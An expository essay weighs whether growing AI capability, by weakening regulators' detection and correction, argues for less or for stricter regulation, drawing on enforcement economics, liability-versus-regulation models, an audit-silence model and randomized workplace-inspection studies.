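# When rising AI capability argues for less regulatory intervention rather than more

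## The argument that regulators should do less as AI gets stronger

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by applying existing law, such as consumer protection or medical licensing, to the people who use AI systems, and by writing new rules for particular uses, such as hiring or policing. In recent years some have also written rules for the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. All of these approaches depend on a public body that can find out what a system does and act on what it finds. Both tasks get harder as systems grow more capable. Some people conclude from this that governments should regulate less, because rules that nobody can enforce achieve little and still cost money. Others conclude that governments need tighter control over systems that nobody can check or stop.

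An imaginary law can illustrate the terms used in this dispute. Suppose every developer must test a new model, before release, for its ability to break into computer networks. *Detection* is the regulator's ability to find out that a developer skipped the test, or that the model is dangerous whatever the test showed. *Correction* is the ability to stop or repair the problem afterwards, for instance by ordering the model offline. A regulator can have detection without correction if the developer releases an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can copy, run and alter it. The regulator may then know exactly what is wrong but be unable to recall the copies. *Enforcement capacity* is the staff, money, expertise, access and legal powers that make detection and correction possible.

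Detection also affects whether firms obey. The *expected penalty* for breaking a rule is the probability of being caught multiplied by the size of the penalty. If the regulator catches one offender in ten and the fine is $10 million, the expected penalty is $1 million, so a developer that saves $2 million by skipping the test gains $1 million on average. If the regulator catches only one in a hundred, the fine would have to be $200 million for the expected penalty to equal the saving.

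The imaginary law is an example of *advance regulation*, which sets requirements that a firm must meet before any harm occurs, such as a test or a licence. The main alternative is *liability*, a legal duty to pay for harm after it occurs. Under liability, officials don't have to judge models beforehand, but somebody must still trace the harm to the developer, and the developer must have the money to pay. Both sides also worry about *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator or a rule comes to serve the firms it should restrain. An agency that has to rely on the industry's experts and tests may end up with rules that suit large firms and that small rivals cannot afford to meet.

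### How fast the systems are changing

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that a model had for the first time completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that by 1 December two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of them, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Zero Energy had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, one of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). An older OpenAI model failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network contained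 a misconfiguration, so the result does not measure what the public could get the models to do. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the people who built the test had expected it to hold for much longer.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, uses a broader measure called the "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The AI computing capacity that the industry adds each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. If that pace held and a law took two years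 to draft, pass and bring into force, the industry would by then be adding capacity about six times as fast as when drafting began.

Researchers disagree about how well METR's time horizons apply to ordinary work. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is more critical. It compared task lengths inferred from benchmark scores with data from inside two AI companies, and at an 80% success rate the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that when Epoch AI gave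 six leading models real tasks from its own office, none met the standard it sets for employees. These findings are good reasons to distrust long extrapolations, but they are less reassuring for regulators, who have to write rules for systems whose abilities specialists measure so differently from the same data.

### Two arguments from the same starting point

The argument for doing less runs as follows.

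1. AI systems are becoming more capable.
2. As they do, regulators find it harder to detect dangerous systems and broken rules, and harder to correct what they find.
3. Each rule therefore prevents less harm for every dollar that it costs firms and the public.
4. Governments should intervene only where a rule prevents enough harm to justify its cost.
5. So governments should intervene less as AI becomes more capable.

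The rival argument begins in the same place.

1. AI systems are becoming more capable.
2. As they do, regulators find it harder to detect dangerous systems and broken rules, and harder to correct what they find.
3. The harm that a dangerous system could do is rising too.
4. A rule that prevents a small share of a very large harm can be worth more than a rule that prevents most of a small one.
5. So governments should tighten their controls, above all those that apply before harm occurs.

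The two camps' premises don't contradict each other, so they can trade evidence for years without either giving way. Suppose a rule costs $20 million a year and prevents half of an expected $100 million of harm. It saves $50 million and is worth keeping. Now suppose detection weakens until the rule prevents only a tenth of the harm. If the expected harm is still $100 million, the rule saves only $10 million and should go. If the harm has grown tenfold, the rule saves $100 million and has a larger net benefit than it did at the start. Economists have worked out formal conditions for dropping a rule, but even in this simple example, each side has to establish whether the potential harm is growing faster than the rule is losing effectiveness.

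The rival argument also has a gap. Preventing even a tenth of a huge harm is worth a great deal, but higher stakes don't justify a rule that has no effect. Anyone who wants tighter controls therefore needs to give some explanation of how they would work.

The premise that both sides accept rests partly on expertise and partly on access. The journalist Alan Rusbridger's *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* (2026) compares AI with the financial derivatives behind the 2008 crash, which members of parliament, regulators and even bank boards failed to understand because almost all the knowledge was inside the firms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading developer. METR got unusually deep access and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the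 right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check those conclusions.

Governments can reduce shortages of this kind by hiring specialists and by passing laws that give regulators the access METR had only by agreement. After 2008, governments tightened bank regulation even though their officials had failed to understand the banks. The argument for doing less depends on enforcement capacity being fixed or too expensive to raise, which has to be shown case by case. The argument is most convincing about correction, because no amount of money can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

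### Futility, inefficiency and backfire

"The rules will not work" can mean three different things, and the evidence that would support each is different.

A *futility argument* is the claim that a rule will not change what happens, so governments should drop it. Open-weight models are the obvious example. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test, one such model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. If a government now ordered developers in its territory to keep such abilities behind safeguards, anyone with the published parameters could carry on as before. The argument is hard to answer for GLM 5.3, but it is weaker for the next, stronger model, which nobody has published yet and which a rule might still delay. Koonin makes a much broader futility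 argument, claiming that nobody can control frontier AI development.

An *inefficiency argument* accepts that a rule has some effect but claims that it costs more than the harm it prevents. If the law required a new simulation as good as Zero Energy for each generation of models, the public would pay for five months of specialist work on a test that might stop distinguishing strong models from stronger ones on its first day. But Zero Energy was useful, since it revealed a jump in ability that its builders had not foreseen, and a typical run cost only $168. AISI also expects to test other companies' models, so one design can be used several times. Whether such a requirement would be worth the money depends on how quickly tests become obsolete and what officials do with the results.

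A *backfire argument* is the claim that a rule worsens the harm it targets. For example, a law might force developers to publish all their evidence about dangerous capabilities, in the hope of slowing a reckless race. Anthropic said it made redactions because the material "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, full publication would speed up the race. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this claim, and the objection applies only to publication, not to a law requiring developers to give the evidence to a regulator in confidence.

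In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), the economist Albert Hirschman traced these arguments through the reactions against the French Revolution, the widening of the vote and the welfare state. Hirschman observed that opponents of a reform seldom attack a popular goal directly. They endorse it and then argue that the reform will produce the opposite (the "perversity" thesis, here called backfire) or change nothing ("futility"). Critics of England's Poor Laws held that relief bred poverty, and Charles Murray said much the same of American welfare in 1984. Hirschman also described a milder objection, that a reform is desirable but has unacceptable costs. This is close to the inefficiency argument, and Hirschman thought it less persuasive to an audience because it requires people to compare very unlike things. A further thesis, "jeopardy", is that a reform endangers some earlier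 achievement, as when critics of AI licensing fear for the freedom to publish research.

Hirschman noticed that the futility and perversity arguments conflict, because a rule cannot both leave a harm unchanged and make it worse. In debates about AI, people sometimes argue both that rules for developers are unenforceable and that they will drive developers abroad to places with no safeguards. These claims are inconsistent, because firms do not move abroad to escape a rule that cannot be enforced against them.

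A familiar argument can still be true. Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur but argued that they are much rarer than critics suppose. Compulsory seatbelts, for example, may make some drivers careless but are very unlikely to increase total deaths. Hirschman also found from the historical record that a 1936 Colombian land law had a variety of useful results, although most local accounts said it had led landowners to evict the tenants it was meant to help. In *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein found that evidence sometimes supports the three theses but that they are often speculation. So anyone who predicts that an AI rule will fail should be asked for the mechanism and the evidence.

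However, one of Hirschman's reasons for optimism applies poorly to AI. The lecture suggests that perverse effects should be rare because governments make policy in small repeated steps and correct each rule in light of the last one. To do that, they have to see what the last rule did. If detection is weakening, a regulator will be slower to notice that a rule has backfired, and a model that changes every few months leaves little time for a second attempt. Reformers have stock phrases too. Hirschman's 1991 book, which grew out of the lecture, lists some of them, including the claim that only immediate action can prevent disaster. The rival argument can easily become that claim when nobody has estimated the harm.

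### Comparing real alternatives

Both camps are also prone to a mistake that the economist Harold Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, called the nirvana approach. People who make it compare an existing, imperfect arrangement with an ideal one and conclude from the gap that the existing arrangement is inefficient. Demsetz wanted economists to compare real institutions with other real institutions, and named three fallacies that the nirvana approach invites: that the grass is greener elsewhere, that there is such a thing as a free lunch, and that people could be different from what they are.

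Demsetz aimed the warning mainly at people who see a market failure and call for the state. It applies to anyone who notes that AI companies underinvest in safety and proposes a licensing agency, but imagines that agency with ample staff, current knowledge and no ties to the industry. A real agency will have vacancies and an outdated test. But the case for doing less often makes the same error in reverse. Someone who objects that a testing rule misses many dangerous models is comparing it with a perfect rule. If the government repeals the rule, some mixture of company policy, insurance, lawsuits and luck will take its place, and that mixture misses dangerous models too. Conversable Economist (2021) makes the related point that Demsetz's argument does not show that all policies turn out badly. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, finds the nirvana approach in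 Demsetz's own earlier paper on property rights.

A comparison has to specify what the government would regulate. Rules about *use* set conditions on what people do with a system, such as a clinic letting one prescribe or a bank letting one decide on loans. Rules about *development* set conditions on the firm that trains a frontier model, such as tests, security for its parameters, or a licence. The premise about detection applies differently to each. A medical regulator can recognise a bad prescription whether a person or an AI wrote it, and patients complain, so a more capable system need not be harder to supervise and may well make fewer errors. But there are very many users, and rules for clinics do nothing to stop a criminal who wants to break into a network. Frontier developers are few and easy to find, but they hold most of the evidence about their models. Someone could therefore consistently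 favour lighter rules for AI in clinics and stricter ones for frontier developers, or the reverse.

Anyone making this argument must also specify what "less" means. A government can cut the number of rules, the cost of complying with them, the number of inspections or the powers of officials, and a reform that lowers one of these may raise another. Replacing a licence with liability requires fewer officials but may leave firms with far larger bills. Replacing a fixed test with a duty to report incidents reduces the work before release but adds to it afterwards. Such changes replace one kind of regulation with another, and whether the result is less regulation depends partly on who is measuring it. When a test like Zero Energy stops working, the premises about weakening detection support retiring that test. To justify less regulation overall, one must also show that no affordable replacement,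 whether a new test, an inspector inside the company or a duty to pay for damage, would do better than having no rule at all.

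## What economic models say about rules that are hard to enforce

Jeremy Bentham argued in the eighteenth century that a penalty should rise as the chance of catching the offender falls. Economists did little more with the idea until Gary Becker turned it into a general theory of enforcement in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968 (Becker, 1974). The essay assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from spending their time and money on something else. It covers tax evasion and white-collar offences as well as robbery, so it applies readily to a firm deciding whether to run a safety test. Becker also asked how many offences a society should permit. The best number is rarely zero, because police, courts and inspectors cost money.

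In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) described the aim of enforcement as the degree of compliance that a society believes it can afford. He treated the expected penalty as the deterrent, so a firm that cares only about its average profit complies when the expected penalty exceeds its gain from a violation.

### Why higher fines stop working

This condition suggests that the government can make up for weak detection cheaply by raising the fine. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, show that in the simplest version of the theory, the government should set fines at the most that offenders can pay and spend less on inspectors. It should also tolerate some harmful violations, because those that benefit the offender nearly as much as they harm everyone else are not worth the inspectors' wages to prevent. A low detection rate or a small but steady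 number of violations is therefore not in itself a reason to repeal a rule, since either may be a sign that the government is enforcing it economically.

Raising fines to offset a low chance of detection stops working once the fine exceeds what the offender owns. For a firm's expected fine to equal the harm it causes, the fine must equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. If a violation does $50 million of harm, the fine must be $100 million when the regulator catches half of all violations and $5 billion when it catches one in a hundred. A firm worth $1 billion cannot pay $5 billion, so its expected loss at the lower detection rate is at most $10 million. It will therefore skip a test that costs $20 million, however large the fine in the statute.

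Very large fines have other drawbacks. Stigler pointed out that a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take $5,000. Similarly, a developer that faced ruin for filing a test report late would have nothing more to fear from hiding the results. Firms also have less reason to obey a rule if the regulator sometimes fines compliant firms by mistake. Polinsky and Shavell cite research suggesting that high penalties can make juries more reluctant to convict and lead offenders to put more effort into concealment. If so, raising a fine to make up for a low detection rate lowers that rate further. Governments can threaten prison when offenders can't pay a larger fine, but someone still has to discover the offence.

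### A worked example

Suppose a developer can save $40 million by skipping a required safety test, and the fine for skipping it is $200 million. The developer complies if the regulator's chance of detecting the violation is at least 20%, since 20% of $200 million is $40 million. At first the chance is 30%, so the expected penalty is $60 million and the developer runs the test. Then its models become more capable and harder to examine, and the chance drops to 10%. The expected penalty is now $20 million, so the developer skips the test.

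The government could restore the detection probability to 0.2 by hiring specialists and building new evaluations, at a cost of 90. The developer would then comply, which would cost it 40. Stigler insisted on counting this second cost, which enforcement agencies tend to leave out. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, reported for 1966 that it had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases about the labelling of furs and textiles, but it had no criterion for judging whether that was too much enforcement or too little.

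If the test prevents 100 of harm, restoring enforcement gives a net result of 100 − 90 − 40 = −30. The government should drop the rule, because leaving it unenforced changes nothing and enforcing it costs more than the harm it prevents. If the test prevents 1,000 of harm, the net result is 870 and the government should pay to restore enforcement. The break-even point is 130 of harm prevented, the sum of the two costs.

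These results assume that all developers are alike, and that each knows the odds, cares only about average profit and complies if it is indifferent. They also assume that the fine is a transfer, so it is not itself a social cost, and that it cannot exceed 200. The limit on the fine matters most. If the developer could pay 400, the government could double the fine and leave detection at 0.1. The expected penalty would be 40 again with no new spending on detection, and a rule that prevents only 100 of harm would produce a gain of 60 instead of a loss of 30. The case for repeal in this example therefore depends on the developer being unable to pay a larger fine, or on the law setting a low cap.

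The effect also depends on how much each developer would save by skipping the test. Suppose that half of them would save only 15. They still comply when the expected penalty falls to 20, so the weakened rule does some good, but it no longer binds the developers with the most to gain from skipping the test. Whether the rule is still worth having depends on which group builds the more dangerous models.

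The example can also be extended over several generations of models. If preventable harm starts at 1,000 and doubles with each generation, while the cost of restoring detection starts at 90 and triples, the rule's benefits exceed its costs for five further generations. At the sixth, enforcement costs 65,610 and compliance costs 40, but the rule prevents only 64,000 of harm, so the government should drop it. If harm tripled and the cost of restoring detection doubled instead, the case for the rule would strengthen with each generation. Neither growth rate is easy to measure for frontier AI.

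### When no enforcement is best

In the example, the developer takes the fine as given, but real companies fight fines by hiring better lawyers than the government has, delaying proceedings for years, lobbying an official's superiors and sometimes paying bribes. In *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) built a model in which a firm can "subvert" enforcement in these ways for a fixed price, and asked which legal arrangement survives.

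In the model, a firm can take a precaution that makes an accident less likely. The government can choose among three arrangements. Regulation fines any firm that a regulator finds without the precaution. Negligence liability makes a firm pay for an accident only if it had not taken the precaution. Strict liability makes a firm pay for every accident, even if it took the precaution. Each arrangement needs a different minimum fine. Suppose the precaution costs 1 per unit of output and lowers the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%, and the regulator notices a missing precaution half the time.

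- Under regulation the fine must be at least 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 per unit of output.
- Under negligence a careless firm pays only when it has an accident, so the fine must be at least 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10.
- Under strict liability a careful firm still pays for its accidents, so only the five-point difference in risk rewards care, and the fine must be at least 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20.

A firm will subvert any fine that exceeds the cost of subverting it, so that cost is the largest fine a government can collect. With these numbers, this limit determines which policies can work, provided that firms which gain nothing from the precaution have few accidents.

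| Price of subversion, per unit of output | Arrangements that can change firms' behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | None |
| 2 to 10 | Regulation |
| 10 to 20 | Regulation and negligence liability |
| Above 20 | Regulation, negligence liability and strict liability |

Under Glaeser and Shleifer's first proposition, having no rule is best in two situations. The first is shown in the top row, where the price of subversion per unit of output is lower than the cost of the precaution divided by the probability of detection. Firms then escape every fine, the harm happens anyway, and the rule adds only wasted spending on lawyers and bribes. The second arises in the second row, where regulation works but the regulator cannot tell which firms benefit from the precaution, so it imposes the cost on all of them. If half the firms gain nothing from the precaution, regulation is better than no rule only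 when an accident causes more than 40 in harm per unit of output.

This is the closest thing in the economic literature to a formal statement of the argument for doing less, and it specifies how weaker detection strengthens that argument. If the regulator's chance of noticing a missing precaution falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the minimum fine rises from 2 to 5. Firms whose price of subversion lies between those figures are no longer deterred, because subversion now costs them less than the fine. If the chance falls below 0.1, regulation needs a larger fine than negligence liability does and loses its advantage over the courts. Growth has a similar effect. If fighting off a regulator costs a firm 600, that is 6 per unit when it produces 100 units but only 1.5 when it produces 400. Frontier developers are big companies that employ many of the people who understand their systems, so they can probably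 delay regulators and dispute technical points at little cost.

Governments can keep a rule enforceable by making it cheaper to obey or by making violations easier to see. Since the minimum fine is the cost of the precaution divided by the probability of detection, halving that cost lets the same fine work with half the probability of detection. To make violations easier to see, governments can use "bright line" requirements, such as a piece of safety equipment or a warning label, whose absence workers and customers can notice and report. Glaeser and Shleifer expect regulation to work best with requirements of this kind. For AI developers, a duty to publish a test report is closer to a bright line than a duty to build a safe model, although the report may reveal little about how dangerous the model is.

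How hard it is to subvert the law can also change. Glaeser and Shleifer devised the model to explain why the United States moved from lawsuits to regulatory agencies between 1887 and 1917. By 1900 industrial accidents were killing about 35,000 people a year, and the families of dead workers received eight months' pay on average and nothing in about 40% of cases. Large companies could outspend or corrupt the courts. Reformers responded by creating regulators that imposed smaller, steadier penalties. They also reformed the civil service and made judges subject to recall, which made officials harder to corrupt. The account fits the history well, but it relies heavily on the journalism of the period and later narrative histories, and Glaeser and Shleifer did not test it statistically against rival explanations.

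Critics doubt that regulators generally do better than courts. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, a *Public Choice* article presented on the website of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argues that both suffer from bias and subversion, so neither is better in general. The important differences, on this view, are whether an institution is centralised and whether rivals can contest its decisions. The objection is partly unfair to the original model, in which subverting a regulator costs a firm the same as subverting a judge, and regulation wins only because its fines are smaller. But that equal cost is an assumption. A company that wins over a single national AI agency has solved its problem everywhere, while a company facing lawsuits in many courts has to win repeatedly. If subverting the agency cost 1.5 and subverting the courts cost 12, the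 best option in the table would be negligence liability with no regulator. Shleifer (2010), in *Efficient Regulation*, concedes that regulators often have far deeper problems than courts and presents the choice as a trade-off.

### Liability or advance regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that the trade-off between liability and regulation depends on: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, some of these factors favor liability and others favor regulation.

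Differences in knowledge mostly favour liability over safety requirements, because a regulator has to know what a sensible precaution is before requiring it, while a firm that expects to pay for harm can work this out for itself. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic illustrated that developers hold most of the evidence about their models. But developers can still miss dangers that come to light only when somebody looks for them. A public body may be better placed to look for hazards such as cyberattacks, where the government knows more about the attackers. In models of staged release, officials and firms can both learn from limited use before they permit more.

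When the possible harm is very large, developers' limited ability to pay is a reason to regulate in advance. Suppose a precaution costs 100 and would remove a 5% chance of a disaster that does 10,000 of damage. It is worth taking because it prevents 500 of expected harm. But a developer with assets of 500 can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is only 25 and it will not spend 100 on the precaution. A developer's assets limit fines in the same way. Small firms that adapt open-weight models would reach this limit long before the largest companies, though some of the disasters people fear from AI would bankrupt any company. Compulsory insurance would raise the limit but not remove it.

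Developers may also avoid being sued. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital has to identify the criminal, establish which model was used, and persuade a court that the developer should have prevented the attack. This is difficult when the model runs on the developer's computers and the developer keeps records, and nearly hopeless when a stranger has copied and altered an open-weight model. Opacity therefore weakens liability as well as regulation, and anyone who wants to replace a testing rule with lawsuits because regulators cannot see inside the models must explain why courts would be more able to do so.

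Liability usually has lower administrative costs than regulation, because courts act only after harm has occurred, while inspectors must also check firms that would never have caused any. This advantage is smaller for frontier models, which have few developers to inspect, and large for the many clinics, banks and employers that use AI systems. In those settings, a typical error does limited damage and the victim usually knows whom to blame. Shavell's factors thus favour liability for most everyday uses of AI and advance regulation for the rare catastrophic risks of frontier models. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the working-paper version of the article, Shavell (1983) found the same pattern reasonable elsewhere, with ordinary accidents left to the courts and serious hazards to health or the environment subject to direct controls.

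A government can use both regulation and liability. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), showed that using both is generally better than relying on either, because regulators lack knowledge and firms cannot always pay damages or may not be sued. A modest testing requirement would constrain developers that have little to lose, and liability would give the others a reason to do more than the test requires.

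Firms may face larger bills under liability partly because courts make mistakes. If courts impose large damages to make up for the cases they miss, even careful firms risk ruin, and some will leave the market or never enter it. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, conclude that safety standards set in advance can encourage innovation by reducing this risk. They argue that a firm that meets the standard should be fully exempt from liability in some situations and face reduced penalties in others. An AI developer might reasonably prefer a known standard to an unpredictable jury, but the public is poorly served if the standard is out of date and meeting it still protects the developer from lawsuits.

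### How missed audits weaken a regulator

In all these models the firm knows how likely detection is. In practice it has to guess, and it learns from what the regulator does. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) analyses a firm and an inspector who deal with each other repeatedly. The firm does not know whether the inspector is "constrained", able to audit only at a low fixed rate, or "functioning", able to choose between low and high effort. Some firms always comply, and the others comply only when it benefits them. An audit can miss a violation, but if it finds one the relationship ends, as it would if the firm lost its licence.

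The trap closes in the following way.

1. A period passes without an audit. This is more likely with a constrained inspector than with a functioning one, even a functioning one that makes little effort, so the firm raises its estimate that the inspector is constrained.
2. More periods pass without an audit, and the estimate keeps rising.
3. Eventually the firm believes that an audit is unlikely even if a functioning inspector would be trying as hard as possible. Every firm that complies only when it pays now violates.
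4. The inspector expects violations, so an inspector who is in fact functioning has every reason to make the maximum effort, and does.
5. The effort has no effect on the firm's belief until it results in an audit. If bad luck or missing access prevents one, the firm becomes more confident still.

The inspector has not become any weaker during this sequence. Only the firm's opinion has changed.

One of Lukyanov's numerical examples shows how quickly a firm's opinion of its inspector can change. A constrained inspector completes an audit in 2% of periods, and a functioning one in 80% if it tries hard. An audit detects 90% of violations. The firm gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 from a detected one, so a firm that thinks only about the current period violates when the chance of an audit is below about 22%. Suppose the firm initially considers the two types of inspector equally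 likely and assumes that a functioning one tries hard. It then puts the chance of an audit at 41% and complies. After one period without an audit, it is 83% sure that the inspector is constrained and puts the chance of an audit at 15%, so it violates. After a second, it puts the chance at about 5%.

A firm that cares about its future holds out longer, because it would lose everything it might earn later if it were caught. Lukyanov proves that a long enough run of missed audits leads to the trap however patient the firm is, unless it already seemed very likely to be honest. But the run that guarantees this result is 61 periods for a rather impatient firm and 9,892 for a very patient one. These are upper limits from the proof, and the real number could be far smaller. The paper shows that the mechanism is possible but contains no evidence about how common it is. Experiments that assign inspections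 at random can test how firms respond.

An audit that finds nothing still shows that the inspector can act, and it makes the firm look more honest. In the example, one clean audit after the first missed audit would raise the expected probability of another from 15% to about 71%, if functioning inspectors kept trying hard. A regulator with few staff might therefore do better to carry out some audits early and visibly than to save its resources for the most suspicious case. By contrast, years of operation without an adverse finding are weak evidence that a company is safe, because the firms that break rules and survive are disproportionately those with weak inspectors.

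Lukyanov also compares two enforcement systems with the same average audit rate. In one, a constrained inspector audits very rarely and a functioning inspector audits very often. The other raises the lower rate and reduces the higher one. Raising the lower rate makes silence from the inspector less encouraging to the firm. It also reduces losses over a limited period if undetected violations are harmful enough compared with the cost of audits. The reduction can be tiny. In one example, the constrained inspector's rate rises from 10% to 10.6% and the functioning inspector's falls from 70% to 40%, but expected losses over two periods fall by less than 0.2%.

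The model applies to AI most directly where access limits the regulator. An agency that has skilled evaluators but depends on developers to let them in may complete few evaluations, and the developers will notice. Urging the agency to try harder would then achieve little. It would need a guaranteed right of entry, shared computing facilities or a reserve of outside testers, all of which raise the minimum. If a government will not pay for any of these, Lukyanov's result strengthens the case for doing less, since the rule will go mostly unenforced and firms will know it. The result assumes that firms can see whether audits take place and that a finding ends the relationship between the regulator and the firm. It does not cover a regulator that imposes a fine and then carries on as before.

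### Weak rules in the wrong place

The weak rules discussed so far have been at worst useless and expensive. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a case in which a weak rule makes products less safe. In the paper's model, a general-purpose developer builds an AI system and invests in its safety. A specialist then adapts the system for a use such as medical screening and can make it safer. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share, but each further improvement in safety costs more than the last. The government can set a minimum level of safety, or "floor", for the developer's system, the specialist's finished product, or both.

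In the paper's simplest example, with no regulation and revenue split equally, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Suppose the government then requires the finished product to reach 0.49, which it already exceeds. The specialist must now meet that minimum however little the developer invests. If the equal split stays fixed, the developer therefore invests nothing, and the specialist does all the work. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises and the specialist barely breaks even. If the companies can renegotiate the split before investing, the amounts change but safety still ends at 0.49.

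The loss of safety can be larger, approaching a quarter. With an equal split, any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety to the level of the floor. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer still prefers to invest as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor just below the unregulated level backfires in every game of this form where both companies receive part of the revenue. They also find the effect in simulations where the companies choose performance as well as safety.

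The remedy in the model is more regulation. In the paper's example, a floor of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist doubles safety and raises both companies' profits by a third. Both would have liked to invest this much without a rule, but neither could trust the other to do its share until the law required it. The table compares this floor with the alternatives, using the model's formulas and an equal split of revenue throughout.

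| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| None | 1 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict floor on the specialist alone also raises safety to 1, but the developer takes all the benefit, and any further cost would drive the specialist out of business. The floor on the developer is therefore partly a way to share the burden. This complicates the common proposal to regulate uses of AI and leave general-purpose models alone. That policy can work if the rules for users are strict, but lenient rules may lead developers to do less about safety.

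Laufer and colleagues assume that everyone can measure safety as a single number and that no company violates a floor. Neither assumption is true of frontier models, and the second removes the problem that the other economic models address. If a government could enforce only one of the two floors, it would have far fewer developers to inspect than specialists, and the table shows that a floor of 0.5 on developers alone would raise safety to 0.75. But that floor would also reduce the developers' profits by a third, which gives them a reason to resist it. The government would next need to find out, in Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, how much it would cost developers to subvert the rule.

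## What field experiments on inspections found

It is hard to measure how much a handful of inspectors can achieve. Inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint, so those workplaces have more injuries than average whatever the inspector does. Injury rates also usually fall after a sudden rise, so an inspector may get credit for a fall that would have happened anyway. Researchers can avoid both problems when a regulator chooses at random which workplaces to inspect.

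### Random safety inspections in the United States

Between 1996 and 2006 California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, picked some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. All had a single site and at least ten employees. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, and that the improvement seemed to last at least five years. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because inspectors often make firms keep fuller safety logs, which can make it look as if inspections cause injuries.

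The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment. Employment at the inspected firms rose by 2.7% relative to the others (95% confidence interval -0.5% to +5.8%). The estimate for sales was close to zero, but its interval was -8.4% to +8.8%, so the study could have missed a serious loss. Levine also argued that if most safety rules were expensive and useless, enforcing them would have raised firms' costs without preventing injuries, and the data showed the reverse. This is evidence against the argument that safety rules are inefficient, but only for rules that firms follow because of an inspection.

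The comparison group is the study's main weakness. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names, so they chose similar firms themselves, some of which the agency may have selected but never visited. A US Department of Labor review therefore treated the study as non-experimental and rated its causal evidence "moderate".

A larger study of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to select workplaces for inspection. It covered 13,251 workplaces, most of them factories, warehouses and nursing homes, with injury rates two to four times the national average. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, an inspection reduced serious injuries by 4% over about four years. The result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). *Improving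 Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later paper by the same researchers, put the reduction at 9%, or 2.4 serious injuries per inspection, over five years. The longer period explains part of the difference. Another likely reason is that the 4% figure isn't adjusted for OSHA's later inspections of 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, which made the two groups more alike.

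An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. At the lower estimate of 0.8 serious injuries prevented per inspection, the agency spent about $4,250 per injury prevented, and at the higher estimate it spent about $1,400. Neither figure includes what firms paid to fix the hazards, but both suggest that inspections are a cheap way to prevent injuries.

Older research supports the same conclusion with less certainty. *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues, 2013) concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but rated the evidence low to very low in quality. A German review of 37 publications, *Scoping review on the effect of occupational health and safety (OSH) interventions*, also found that inspections are generally associated with fewer injuries.

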